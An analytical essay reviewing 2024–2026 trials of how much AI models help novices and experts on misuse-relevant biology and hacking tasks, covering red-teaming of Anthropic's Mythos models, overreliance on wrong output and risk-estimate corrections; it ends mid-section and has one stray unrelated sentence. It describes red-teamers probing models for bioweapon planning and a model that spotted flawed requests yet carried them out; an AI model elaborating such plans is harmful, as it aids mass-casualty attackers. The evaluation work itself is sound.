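Two trials from 2026 gave novices hard biology tasks and leading AI models from mid-2025, with seemingly contradictory results. In the laboratory trial, novices completed a sequence of tasks about as rarely with LLMs as without them. In the other trial, novices answered questions at a computer and were right far more often with LLMs. The laboratory researchers suspect that novices couldn't recognise the models' mistakes, while the researchers who ran the computer-based trial think novices didn't follow the models enough.

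### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people run by the research nonprofit Active Site. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, so they were novices at laboratory work, but some already had a background in biology.

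The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using LLMs.

The five tasks used low-risk materials to model parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their results didn't know who had used LLMs.

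| Share who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result, in the last row, is based on five successes in the internet group and four in the LLM group. Two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, and outside forecasters had also expected them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

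The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. LLM users also reached 21 of the 22 tracked stages in greater numbers than the internet group, and learned to grow cells about six days sooner on average. LLMs therefore probably helped a little, but probably didn't triple novices' chances of success.

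### How did novices use the models?

LLM users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so they didn't simply ignore the models. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for assembling DNA. LLM users asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but requested the correct ones at similar rates. AI also made the consultants working on the brand case faster without making them more accurate.

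Among LLM users, the amount of text exchanged per session didn't significantly predict success at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers tested this. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large benefit from heavier use. Heavy use could also be a sign of trouble, since someone whose cells keep dying has more to ask about.

Between the second week and the eighth, the LLM users came to think that LLMs were helping them less, while people in the internet group increasingly believed that LLMs would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

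This loss of trust suggests that novices noticed something was wrong. In a laboratory, a failed experiment can show people that a model is unreliable even if they never meant to check its advice. But they may learn only that the model is often wrong, and still not know which particular answers to reject.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices "may lack the foundational knowledge to recognize incorrect or incomplete responses", whereas experts can evaluate a model's suggestions and ask better questions. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The trial included no experts, and they didn't report how often participants saw wrong advice and then followed or rejected it. One of the trial's organisers, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), lists the need to search hundreds of pages for wrong advice as a challenge for future trials.

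The trial's closest test of the hypothesis was whether prior biology experience changed the effect of LLMs on growing cells. It made no significant difference (P = 0.27). If anything, people with more experience gained less from LLMs, perhaps because they needed less help. But participants had very little experience, with a median score of 3 or 4 on a 30-point scale, so we can learn almost nothing from this result about how a trained biologist would have handled the same output.

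### Wrong choices in the notebooks

A later reanalysis provides better evidence about mistakes. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND reexamined the chat transcripts and the participants' notebooks. They focused on how participants chose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them, a part of the DNA task that can be done entirely on a computer.

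In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested any materials had requested the correct ones. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and the original coding still counted them as correct. The notebooks gave a different picture of what people did in their last attempt:

| LLM users who requested materials | Number |
|---|---|
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
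| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but didn't succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

About half of these people were therefore still working from a plan that couldn't succeed when they gave up or ran out of time. The wrong choice was a critical failure because careful lab work couldn't fix it. Participants could get sequencing results for their DNA within a day, but a novice who learns that a product is wrong still doesn't know which decision ruined it.

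Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. This is where the trial comes closest to showing that novices acted on wrong output. But the notebook counts alone can't establish overreliance, because a person who used the wrong pieces might have followed a bad recommendation, misunderstood a good one or chosen without asking a model. The counts also can't show whether people with only the internet chose better.

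By a rough calculation, the success rate of the whole LLM group could have been 32% instead of 16% without these errors. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That is probably too optimistic, because people who chose well were probably better at the rest of the task too. But a model that gets this one decision right could still provide a sizeable benefit.

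Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that newer models handle poor prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. A novice using a current model may therefore get the right answer more often and have fewer wrong answers to recognise.

### Biology questions on a computer

The second trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, took place entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI.

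Ten of the participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without LLMs. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, with or without LLMs. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours, and LLM users could consult several models.

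These novices' odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high with LLMs as without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. They describe the novices as 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is the ratio of odds.

The effect is still large, and it was larger on some tests. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 out of 1 with the internet alone and 0.413 with LLMs. The table compares the scores of novices who had LLMs with those of models working alone and of experts, where the researchers reported them.

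| Test | Novices with LLMs | LLMs alone | Experts without LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.277 | – | 0.222 |
| Human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 0.310 |
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.325 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (varied expert questions) | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) | – |

Novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts worked without an LLM and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes. The comparison therefore doesn't show how experts would have scored with the same model and the same amount of time.

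LLMs made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Everyone had received the most important scientific paper for the task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this changed the task from searching for information to reading, so the group without LLMs needed less help.

### Did the novices trust the models too little?

On the molecular biology test, novices with LLMs scored 0.253, while a model alone scored 0.492. The novices therefore correctly answered at most about half of the questions that the model got right. On LAB-Bench, the same calculation gives at most 70%.

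Zhang and colleagues interpret gaps like these as a sign of underreliance. They add that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better, although they give no figure for this link. Such a link would be unsurprising, since the models were far stronger in biology than the novices. But the correlation could also arise because some questions were easy for the models. On those questions, several models would give the same clear answer, which participants would be more willing to accept and which would usually be correct.

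Matching the model-alone scores of 0.492 and 0.605 was also harder than it looks, because those scores appear to come from the best-performing model on each test, and participants had no way to know which model that was. On the pathogen test, where the average model's score is available, the novices almost exactly matched it, so they did about as well as someone who picked a model at random and copied its answers.

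The scoring probably widened the gap too. Many questions asked people to select all the true statements from a list, and a single mistake lost the whole mark. Even a novice who underrelied only slightly, by overruling the model on one statement, could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of participants tried to verify the models' output. The figure comes from participants' own notes, which an LLM sorted into categories, and one mention of cross-checking was enough to count. It doesn't show how often participants checked or whether they caught any errors. No whole number of people out of 57 or fewer gives 83.1%, but 64 out of 77 does, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once.

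By the same method, 80.5% asked a model for a direct answer at least once, and 51.9% were unsure which of several models to believe. One participant noticed that two models contradicted each other and went to outside sources. Comparing models is a useful check for novices because they can see that two answers conflict without knowing any biology. But it doesn't help when the models make the same mistake, and someone still has to find out which answer is right.

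Other evidence from the same trial looks more like overreliance. When LLM users said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average. The internet group scored about 35% at that confidence level, so LLMs made people's confidence a somewhat better guide to their accuracy. But LLM users reported very high confidence much more often, so more of them may well have been certain of a wrong answer and seen no reason to keep checking.

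Zhang and colleagues also say that plausible but wrong answers often hindered participants more than refusals did. They give no figures for this either, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that the novices' main fault was scepticism, because a wrong answer can lead people astray only if they believe it.

The same novices probably followed some wrong answers and rejected some right ones. The researchers didn't report scores separately for right and wrong output, so we can't tell which error lowered the novices' scores more.

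The novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. I would put little weight on this. The test had only 18 questions, with one participant for each, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early because a few people found the full questions online.

All the written tests depended on the same ten people, so a few unusually good or bad users could have shifted the results. Some participants in the trial also had experience testing LLMs or writing prompts, so they may have been more skilled with AI than most people.

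### What happened when a model misled people at Los Alamos?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) is a much smaller pilot study, useful mainly because the researchers watched people work. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no experience of laboratory biology. Each tried a three-day procedure in which bacteria make a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

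Three of the five ChatGPT users completed every stage at the first attempt, compared with one of the five others. After a second attempt, four ChatGPT users and three of the others had done so. Tests then confirmed the protein in samples from three of those four ChatGPT users and two of the other three people. Staff helped people who were stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt. With so few participants and this much help, we can't tell whether ChatGPT made a difference.

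In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It gave them confident instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red buttons, which caused substantial confusion. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, but users then complained that its long, detailed answers slowed the work down.

Novices can spot some wrong output without expertise, such as a reference to a red button that isn't there, although they still have to find out what to do instead. But in the Active Site trial, a wrong piece of DNA would have looked to a novice like any other material until the experiment failed, and perhaps afterwards too.

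### Why do the two larger trials seem to disagree?

The models probably don't explain the difference between the trials, because both used mostly the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Part of the apparent difference arises because the laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, while the computer-based trial's 4.16 is an odds ratio. For growing cells, the laboratory task where LLM users had their clearest advantage, the odds ratio was about 1.8. The computer-based trial still found a much larger effect, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the headline figures.

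A more important difference is how accurate the models were compared with their users. On the computer tasks, novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, so even a model that was wrong more than half the time could help them a lot. In the laboratory, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which left less room for improvement. The models were also often wrong on the DNA task.

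This may also explain why one team blames underreliance and the other blames overreliance. A novice who accepts most output but rejects some at random would look underreliant on questions where the models do far better than the novice, and overreliant on a task where the models are usually wrong. The novices in both trials could have had the same poor judgement of AI output, although neither trial tested this directly.

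The trials also differ in how many things a person had to get right. Some questions in the computer-based trial needed several correct judgements, but a mistake on one question didn't affect the next, whereas the laboratory sequence needed a long run of correct decisions. As Active Site points out, the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of getting through each. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, only 1–2% of either group would have finished. In fact 5–7% did, partly because people had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus, and partly, I suspect, because the most able people did well at everything.

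The ability to catch errors is much more valuable in a long sequence of decisions. Suppose a project needs ten decisions and a model is right 90% of the time on each. Someone who accepts everything has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, while someone who notices and fixes half of the errors has a 60% chance. On a single decision, the same skill would raise the chance of being right only from 90% to 95%. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of errors, but only for people who can work out what went wrong.

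AI can still help people complete a long sequence of tasks. If LLMs made people 1.25 times as likely to succeed at each of three tasks, people would be nearly twice as likely to finish all three. The benefit can be hard to see when most people get stuck at a step where the model doesn't help. In the Active Site trial, that step was probably assembling DNA, which more than 80% of each group failed to do.

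Physical skill, the most popular explanation, clearly matters, but it explains the poor results of both laboratory groups better than it explains why LLMs helped so little. Of the 29 LLM users who had a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 still didn't succeed. Participants in the computer-based trial never had to carry out their answers. But LLMs helped most clearly with growing cells, a task that depends on a trained eye and careful handling, and the one task on which LLM users did slightly worse began with a problem they could have solved on a screen.

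Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells difficult for this reason, and were surprised by how many managed it with only the internet. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), argue more generally that biosecurity experts risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience. The Active Site results give this some support, though growing cells is a long way from completing a whole project.

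Differences in skill with AI could also have contributed. In the laboratory trial, 40% of LLM users never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Those who uploaded more images weren't more successful at growing cells, so it is unclear how much not uploading images affected the others' results. The trial's organiser also suggests, in the article for METR, that many participants may have been slow to learn how best to use the models. The trial could therefore underestimate how much the same models would help people with more practice using them, even if those people knew no more biology.

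## Do experts gain more than novices on misuse-relevant tasks?

The trials don't show a consistent advantage for either group. In the one early biology trial that compared experts with students directly, the experts gained more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Anthropic's 2026 trials mostly involved trained scientists. Specialists did better than scientists from neighbouring fields in some exercises and worse in another.

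If a trial reports only uplift, even a clear difference between experts and novices would reveal little about reliance, because the trial can't separate the possible explanations. Experts may gain more from AI because they catch its errors, ask better questions and so get better answers, or can carry out advice that a novice couldn't. They may also gain less because they have less to learn.

Uplift is an especially poor guide to overreliance when novices start near zero, as they often do on these tasks, because they have few correct answers to lose by following wrong output. Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time, and the questions it gets wrong are no harder than the rest. A novice who would be right 5% of the time alone loses only 2 percentage points by following every wrong answer, while an expert who would be right 60% of the time alone could lose 24.

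### Early trials

OpenAI published the first large comparison, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, in January 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students with some knowledge of biology, and compared those who had GPT-4 with those who had only the internet. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

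The experts' gain in accuracy was three and a half times the students', but the difference may be due to chance. If half of each group had GPT-4, and scores within a group typically varied by about two points, the gap between the two gains (0.63) would be smaller than its standard error (about 0.8), which is how much it would typically vary by chance. The true effect could well have been larger for the students. And if the experts did gain more, we can't tell from the averages whether they rejected more of GPT-4's mistakes or just got better answers from it.

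Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the think tank RAND also published a trial in 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They tested 36 people, including experts, students and novices, in mixed teams. Access to one LLM slightly lowered the scores of the teams' plans and access to another slightly raised them, but neither difference was significant. Mixed teams may resemble real groups of attackers, but their scores don't show whether experts or novices gained more. If a novice believed a wrong answer and a colleague corrected it, the plan wouldn't show that either had happened. The participants also used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards.

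Esvelt's *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) is more informative about errors. Graduate-trained biologists who were new to the subject tried to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. Those with LLMs did slightly worse than those without, though again the difference wasn't significant. The models' invented claims misled some of these adjacent experts despite their general training in biology. Specialists might have spotted the inventions, but the trial didn't include any.

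### PhD biologists and the model's remaining errors

In an early 2025 trial, Anthropic found mild uplift among novices, but their best plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In another Anthropic trial later that year, PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a virology task as those with only the internet. The two trials used different models and tasks, so they don't show which group gains more.

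Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, gave PhD-level biologists a similar virology task. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult procedure that other scientists had already published. None had expertise in biological weapons or defence against them, so for this task most were probably adjacent experts. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures.

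| | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable.

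The model did about as well without a biologist as with one. All five of its solo attempts scored at or above the median for the people who used it. The simplest explanation is that the biologists missed many of the model's errors. But the averages would also match if they caught some of its mistakes and added a similar number of their own, or if they never asked about steps it would have got right. Anthropic doesn't report which failures the two sets of protocols had in common. The solo runs also had extra tools, which may have prevented some errors. The biologists had doctoral training, but their protocols still contained critical failures.

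Small differences between these groups are hard to interpret. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. With only ten people in each group, a few weak protocols could also account for the difference.

In a second trial, Anthropic asked ten PhD-level biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Outside graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases, participants proposed unworkable ideas, and the model developed them in detail without flagging the problem.

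Those errors came from the users, and the model's elaboration probably made them look sounder. Specialists would be less likely to propose an unworkable idea, so they could do better with such a model even if they checked its output no more carefully than anyone else.

Anthropic contrasts the biologists' plans with those of specialists who used the same model in a separate exercise. The specialists consistently produced largely feasible plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. This is plausible, but the specialists judged their own plans, while outside graders judged the biologists'. Anthropic also accepts that experts can produce credible plans without the model, so the quality of their plans doesn't show how much they gained from it.

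### Do people overestimate the help they get?

The specialists in that exercise were red-teamers, who try to misuse a model so that its developer can learn what it makes possible. More than a dozen of them tested Mythos Preview and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several independently concluded that it helps users most in the fields they know least. One warned that it may seem that way partly because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field.

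The warning applies to any trial that asks people how much AI helped them. Suppose a model gives a specialist and an outsider the same ten suggestions, three of them wrong. The specialist spots all three errors and counts seven good suggestions, several of which they already knew, while the outsider spots none and counts ten. The outsider then reports more help than the specialist, despite being about to act on three wrong suggestions.

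Something like this may have happened in Anthropic's June 2026 planning trial of Claude Mythos 5. Each of the five teams had a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled LLM user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps.

All five teams also settled on the same broad approach, perhaps because it was the most promising one. But Anthropic reports that testers of the next version, Mythos 5.1, found that it converged on the same design however they prompted it. If Mythos 5 behaved similarly, the teams may have relied more on the model's suggestions than on their own judgment.

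Experts' ratings aren't a firm standard either. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 on the same scale from 0 to 4, two gave it a 3 (comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist) and one gave it a 0 (no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search). The third expert may have noticed more errors, already known more of the material, or had a bad session. Only the first explanation would be evidence that expertise helps people rely on AI appropriately.

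### Two conflicting results with Mythos 5

Anthropic's findings on whether experts gain more from Mythos 5 are hard to reconcile. In chemistry, users with more scientific expertise got more out of the model. In an exercise on plant disease, access to the model seemed to have "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

The chemistry conclusion draws on a trial and a red-teaming exercise. In the trial, seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic calls them non-experts because they weren't specialists in chemical weapons, but they were not novices. Their uplift was mostly moderate, while the specialist red-teamers rated the uplift as close to what consulting a specialist would provide, and occasionally higher.

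This fits the idea that experts get more from the model, but Anthropic gives no scores broken down by users' expertise. It also attributes better results to both expertise and "model elicitation", or skill at getting good output from a model, so a specialist with more practice at prompting might do better for either reason. Specialists would presumably have done better without the model too, so better results with it don't show that they gained more from it.

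The chemistry testers found one fault that suggests why expertise would help. Mythos 5 presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up, and testers could tell which only by recalculating them. Someone who can't do the calculation has no good basis for deciding which figures to accept.

In the plant-disease exercise, which was defensive, six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an LLM expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

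This result is striking, but the sample is very small. If the two kinds of team had been equally good, the generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. One unusually skilled LLM expert could also have determined a team's rank, regardless of how much its biologist knew.

In September, Anthropic reported a second run of the exercise, in which two specialist teams and three generalist teams worked with Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists scored slightly higher. But the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

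Anthropic thinks the specialists kept a modest advantage because they could spot small technical problems and suggest alternatives. For example, they noticed that combining several disease-resistance genes involved a trade-off, because the genes act on connected biological pathways. The model hadn't mentioned this, and there are few other concrete reports from these trials of an expert catching something the model missed.

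The effect on the scores was small, but the scores may understate its importance because the graders could judge only written plans, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. A trade-off that lowers a team's score by a few marks could make the whole strategy fail in a field.

Neither exercise had teams working without AI, so neither measured uplift directly. In June, graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. In September, seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. These estimates suggest a large benefit but don't show whether specialists or generalists gained more. The generalists matched the specialists when both used AI, so if the specialists would have done much better without it, as seems likely, the generalists gained more.

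The different set-ups may explain part of the conflict. Each plant biologist worked with an LLM expert who could help question the model, while the chemists had to question it on their own. The subject might matter too, because a strategy for protecting a crop may depend more on combining published research, which Mythos 5 did well, and less on exact calculations, which it sometimes got wrong. But the two plant exercises had 11 teams in total and only seven chemists in the trial used the model, so chance could explain much of the conflict.

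The plant results are also weak evidence about novices, because the generalists had PhDs and were experts in adjacent fields. Their expertise was much closer to a plant pathologist's than to that of someone who last studied biology at school.

### Newer models and less obvious mistakes

Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming for Claude Opus 5, released in July, because it judged the model did not extend Mythos 5's capabilities in this area. It repeated its view that getting the full scientific benefit from a model is error-prone even for expert researchers with a lot of LLM experience.

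Automated tests are a poor substitute for trials with people and can also miss differences between models. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several biology tests, but did much worse when Anthropic asked each to run a 24-hour protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 and another delivered none.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's own science fellows received instructions similar to the expert red-teamers'. The fellows' plans were rated only marginally feasible, with significant gaps, while the experts rated their own plans as largely feasible. People with less relevant expertise therefore seem to have produced worse plans with the same model. But nobody did the task without AI, so the difference could simply reflect what the experts already knew. The experts may also have rated their own plans too generously.

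The kinds of errors AI models make seem to be changing. Invented claims misled Esvelt's participants, and in June testers still found made-up citations and data in Mythos 5's output. According to Anthropic, by September Mythos 5.1 almost never made up citations but sometimes misrepresented the findings of real research.

A careful novice can often catch an invented paper by searching for its title, but has to understand a real paper to see that it doesn't support a claim. This fits the earlier suggestion that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to see, at least for novices. A stronger model's output may also be easier to read. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the latest versions communicate more clearly than earlier ones. Clear writing can help an expert find a weak step in an argument, but may make the argument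 more convincing to a novice.

Catching an error also helps only if someone can correct it. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5 recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes, so a user would sometimes have needed to know the right answer themselves. Mythos 5.1 revises its plans readily, so a novice who only suspects an error could get further with it, provided the revision is right.

### Cybersecurity

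*CyberSecEval 3* (2024) tested 62 Meta employees, half with experience in offensive security (the experts) and half without (the novices). Each person attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. The novices got somewhat further with the model and the experts slightly less far, but neither change was statistically significant.

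This is the opposite of the pattern in OpenAI's biology trial. The model's knowledge may have fallen between the novices' and the experts', so that the experts had little to learn from it and wasted time on its bad advice. But everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, so this trial is weak evidence of what either group could do with AI today.

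More recent cybersecurity results come mostly from models working alone. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview could autonomously find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. When a model can do a whole task, its user's ability to judge each step matters less.

Software also tends to give quick feedback. A model can often run a program, see whether it works, and use any errors to try again. Biology experiments give slower feedback, which may not show which decision was wrong, as with the DNA task in the Active Site trial. Overreliance may therefore hold novices back less in cybersecurity than in biology. This is an inference from how the work is done, and a trial with novices, experts and a current model could easily prove it wrong.

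### Same model, same task, known errors

No published misuse trial appears to have given novices and domain experts the same model, the same task and a known set of wrong outputs. OpenAI and Meta both tested people with clearly different levels of expertise, but their results combine the effects of right and wrong advice. Anthropic's plant-disease exercises gave specialists and generalists the same model and task, but the generalists weren't novices, and the results don't show how many of the model's errors each team accepted.

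An outside red team tested whether Mythos 5 would correct its users' mistakes. It gave the model requests that contained scientific flaws, and found that the model often detected the flaws but carried out the requests anyway. To test instead whether novices and experts would correct a model's mistakes, researchers would have to show both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice and record what each person did with it.

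Researchers could use a harmless task to test whether novices miss more of a model's errors than specialists do. They could repeat the plant-disease exercise with complete novices as well as specialists, insert a few errors into the model's output, and count how many remained in each team's final plan. They could also learn more from finished trials. The 18 critical failures in Anthropic's virology trial could serve as a list of errors to look for. Comparing participants' conversations with their final protocols would show which of those errors came from the model and which the biologists caught.

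## How should reliance change an estimate of novice uplift?

Risk assessors rarely have a trial of the relevant people using the relevant model, so they have to infer what a novice could do with AI from other evidence, such as the model's test scores, a trial of trained scientists, or a trial of paid volunteers. Reliance affects each of these inferences differently, so assessors can't account for novices believing wrong answers by taking the same percentage off every estimate.

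### From a model's score to a novice's

Novices will usually do worse with a model than the model's test score suggests. METR points out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, novices in the Active Site trial had access to o3 and other leading models, yet they completed the core laboratory tasks about as rarely as people without them.

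A person who copied every answer from the model on a written test would get exactly the model's score, so overreliance can't explain a lower one. Novices score lower when they ask poor questions or overrule right answers, and in a laboratory they may also carry out the advice badly. But overreliance does stop them from doing better than the model, so the model's own score is close to the highest that someone who can't catch its errors can get. An expert may be able to beat it.

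The wording of tests may also make a model look more useful to novices than it is. Hong and colleagues note that many biology benchmarks use questions experts wrote in technical language. A novice has to describe the same problem without knowing the terms or which details matter.

Even a model with very high test scores can need an expert's judgement. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that this OpenAI model scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's scientists found it meaningfully helpful, but they still had to make up for its limited judgement. A novice might not notice where it needed correcting.

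Some published risk estimates depend on how well models score when tested alone. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the experts assumed that novices would get the full benefit of these capabilities, 1.5% is probably too high, though some may have already allowed for novices benefiting less.

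### From trained scientists to novices

A trial of experts measures how well they performed with AI and how much they gained from it, and the two results need different corrections when used to estimate results for novices. Novices will usually perform worse than experts because they catch fewer errors and ask poorer questions. But they may gain more because they start from a lower level and accept more of the correct output.

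The first correction depends on how many of the model's errors the experts in the trial caught. The PhD biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview had about as many critical failures as the model did alone, so they may have caught few of its mistakes. If so, novices in their place would miss few additional mistakes, though they could still have less laboratory skill and ask worse questions. The correction should be larger for a trial of specialists in the exact task.

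### From paid volunteers to a determined actor

Someone determined to succeed could probably do better than the average trial participant. The Active Site participants had 156 hours over eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues barred them from studying the tasks at home, posting on forums or messaging anyone for help. A determined person could take longer, try more often and learn which kinds of advice to distrust. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

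Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be in real life. The researchers supplied a working laboratory, simplified some tasks and switched off the models' safety classifiers. An assessor who corrects for the volunteers' limited time should correct for these advantages too.

Few people are very persistent, however. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 32% of would-be attackers who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. In a survey that Righetti uses, the median respondent thought that someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering had a 0.8% chance of recreating a known virus after three months of effort and a 7% chance after a year. Together, the survey's answers imply that 85% of successes would come from people who put in at least six months.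 An eight-week trial of ordinary volunteers therefore reveals little about the few persistent people who would account for most successes.

People who overrely on a model also gain less from persistence. Another six months helps someone who can work out what went wrong, but someone who keeps asking the same model may keep getting the same wrong answer.

### When every step has to be right

In many dangerous projects, a single critical failure ruins the whole attempt. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives this as the reason for making success at all three core tasks the trial's main measure. A simple equation shows what catching errors is worth in such a project:

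success = (p + (1 − p)·c)^n

Here p is the model's accuracy on each step, c is the chance that the user catches and fixes an error, and n is the number of steps. The expression in brackets is the chance that a step ends up right, either because the model was right or because the user corrected its error. It is the earlier equation for assisted accuracy on a single answer, assuming the user never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

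Suppose a project has 18 steps, a novice fixes 10% of the model's errors, and an expert fixes 60%. These numbers are invented.

| Model's accuracy per step | Model's plan, unchecked | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 3% | 22% |
| 90% | 15% | 18% | 48% |
| 98% | 70% | 72% | 87% |

The expert is about eight times as likely as the novice to succeed with the weakest model, 2.6 times as likely with the middle one and 1.2 times as likely with the best. Better models leave fewer errors for the expert to catch.

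To get uplift from these figures, we subtract each person's chance of success without AI. Suppose that chance is 1% for the novice and 30% for the expert. With the model that is right 90% of the time, the novice gains 17 percentage points and the expert 18. With the 98% model, the novice gains 71 points and the expert 57. An assessor who saw only the expert's results would overestimate the novice's chance of success with both models but underestimate the novice's gain from the 98% model.

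### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The equation assumes that errors are independent and that the user has one attempt, carries out every step flawlessly, and never rejects a right answer. The table below changes one assumption at a time, for a model that is right on 90% of steps on average.

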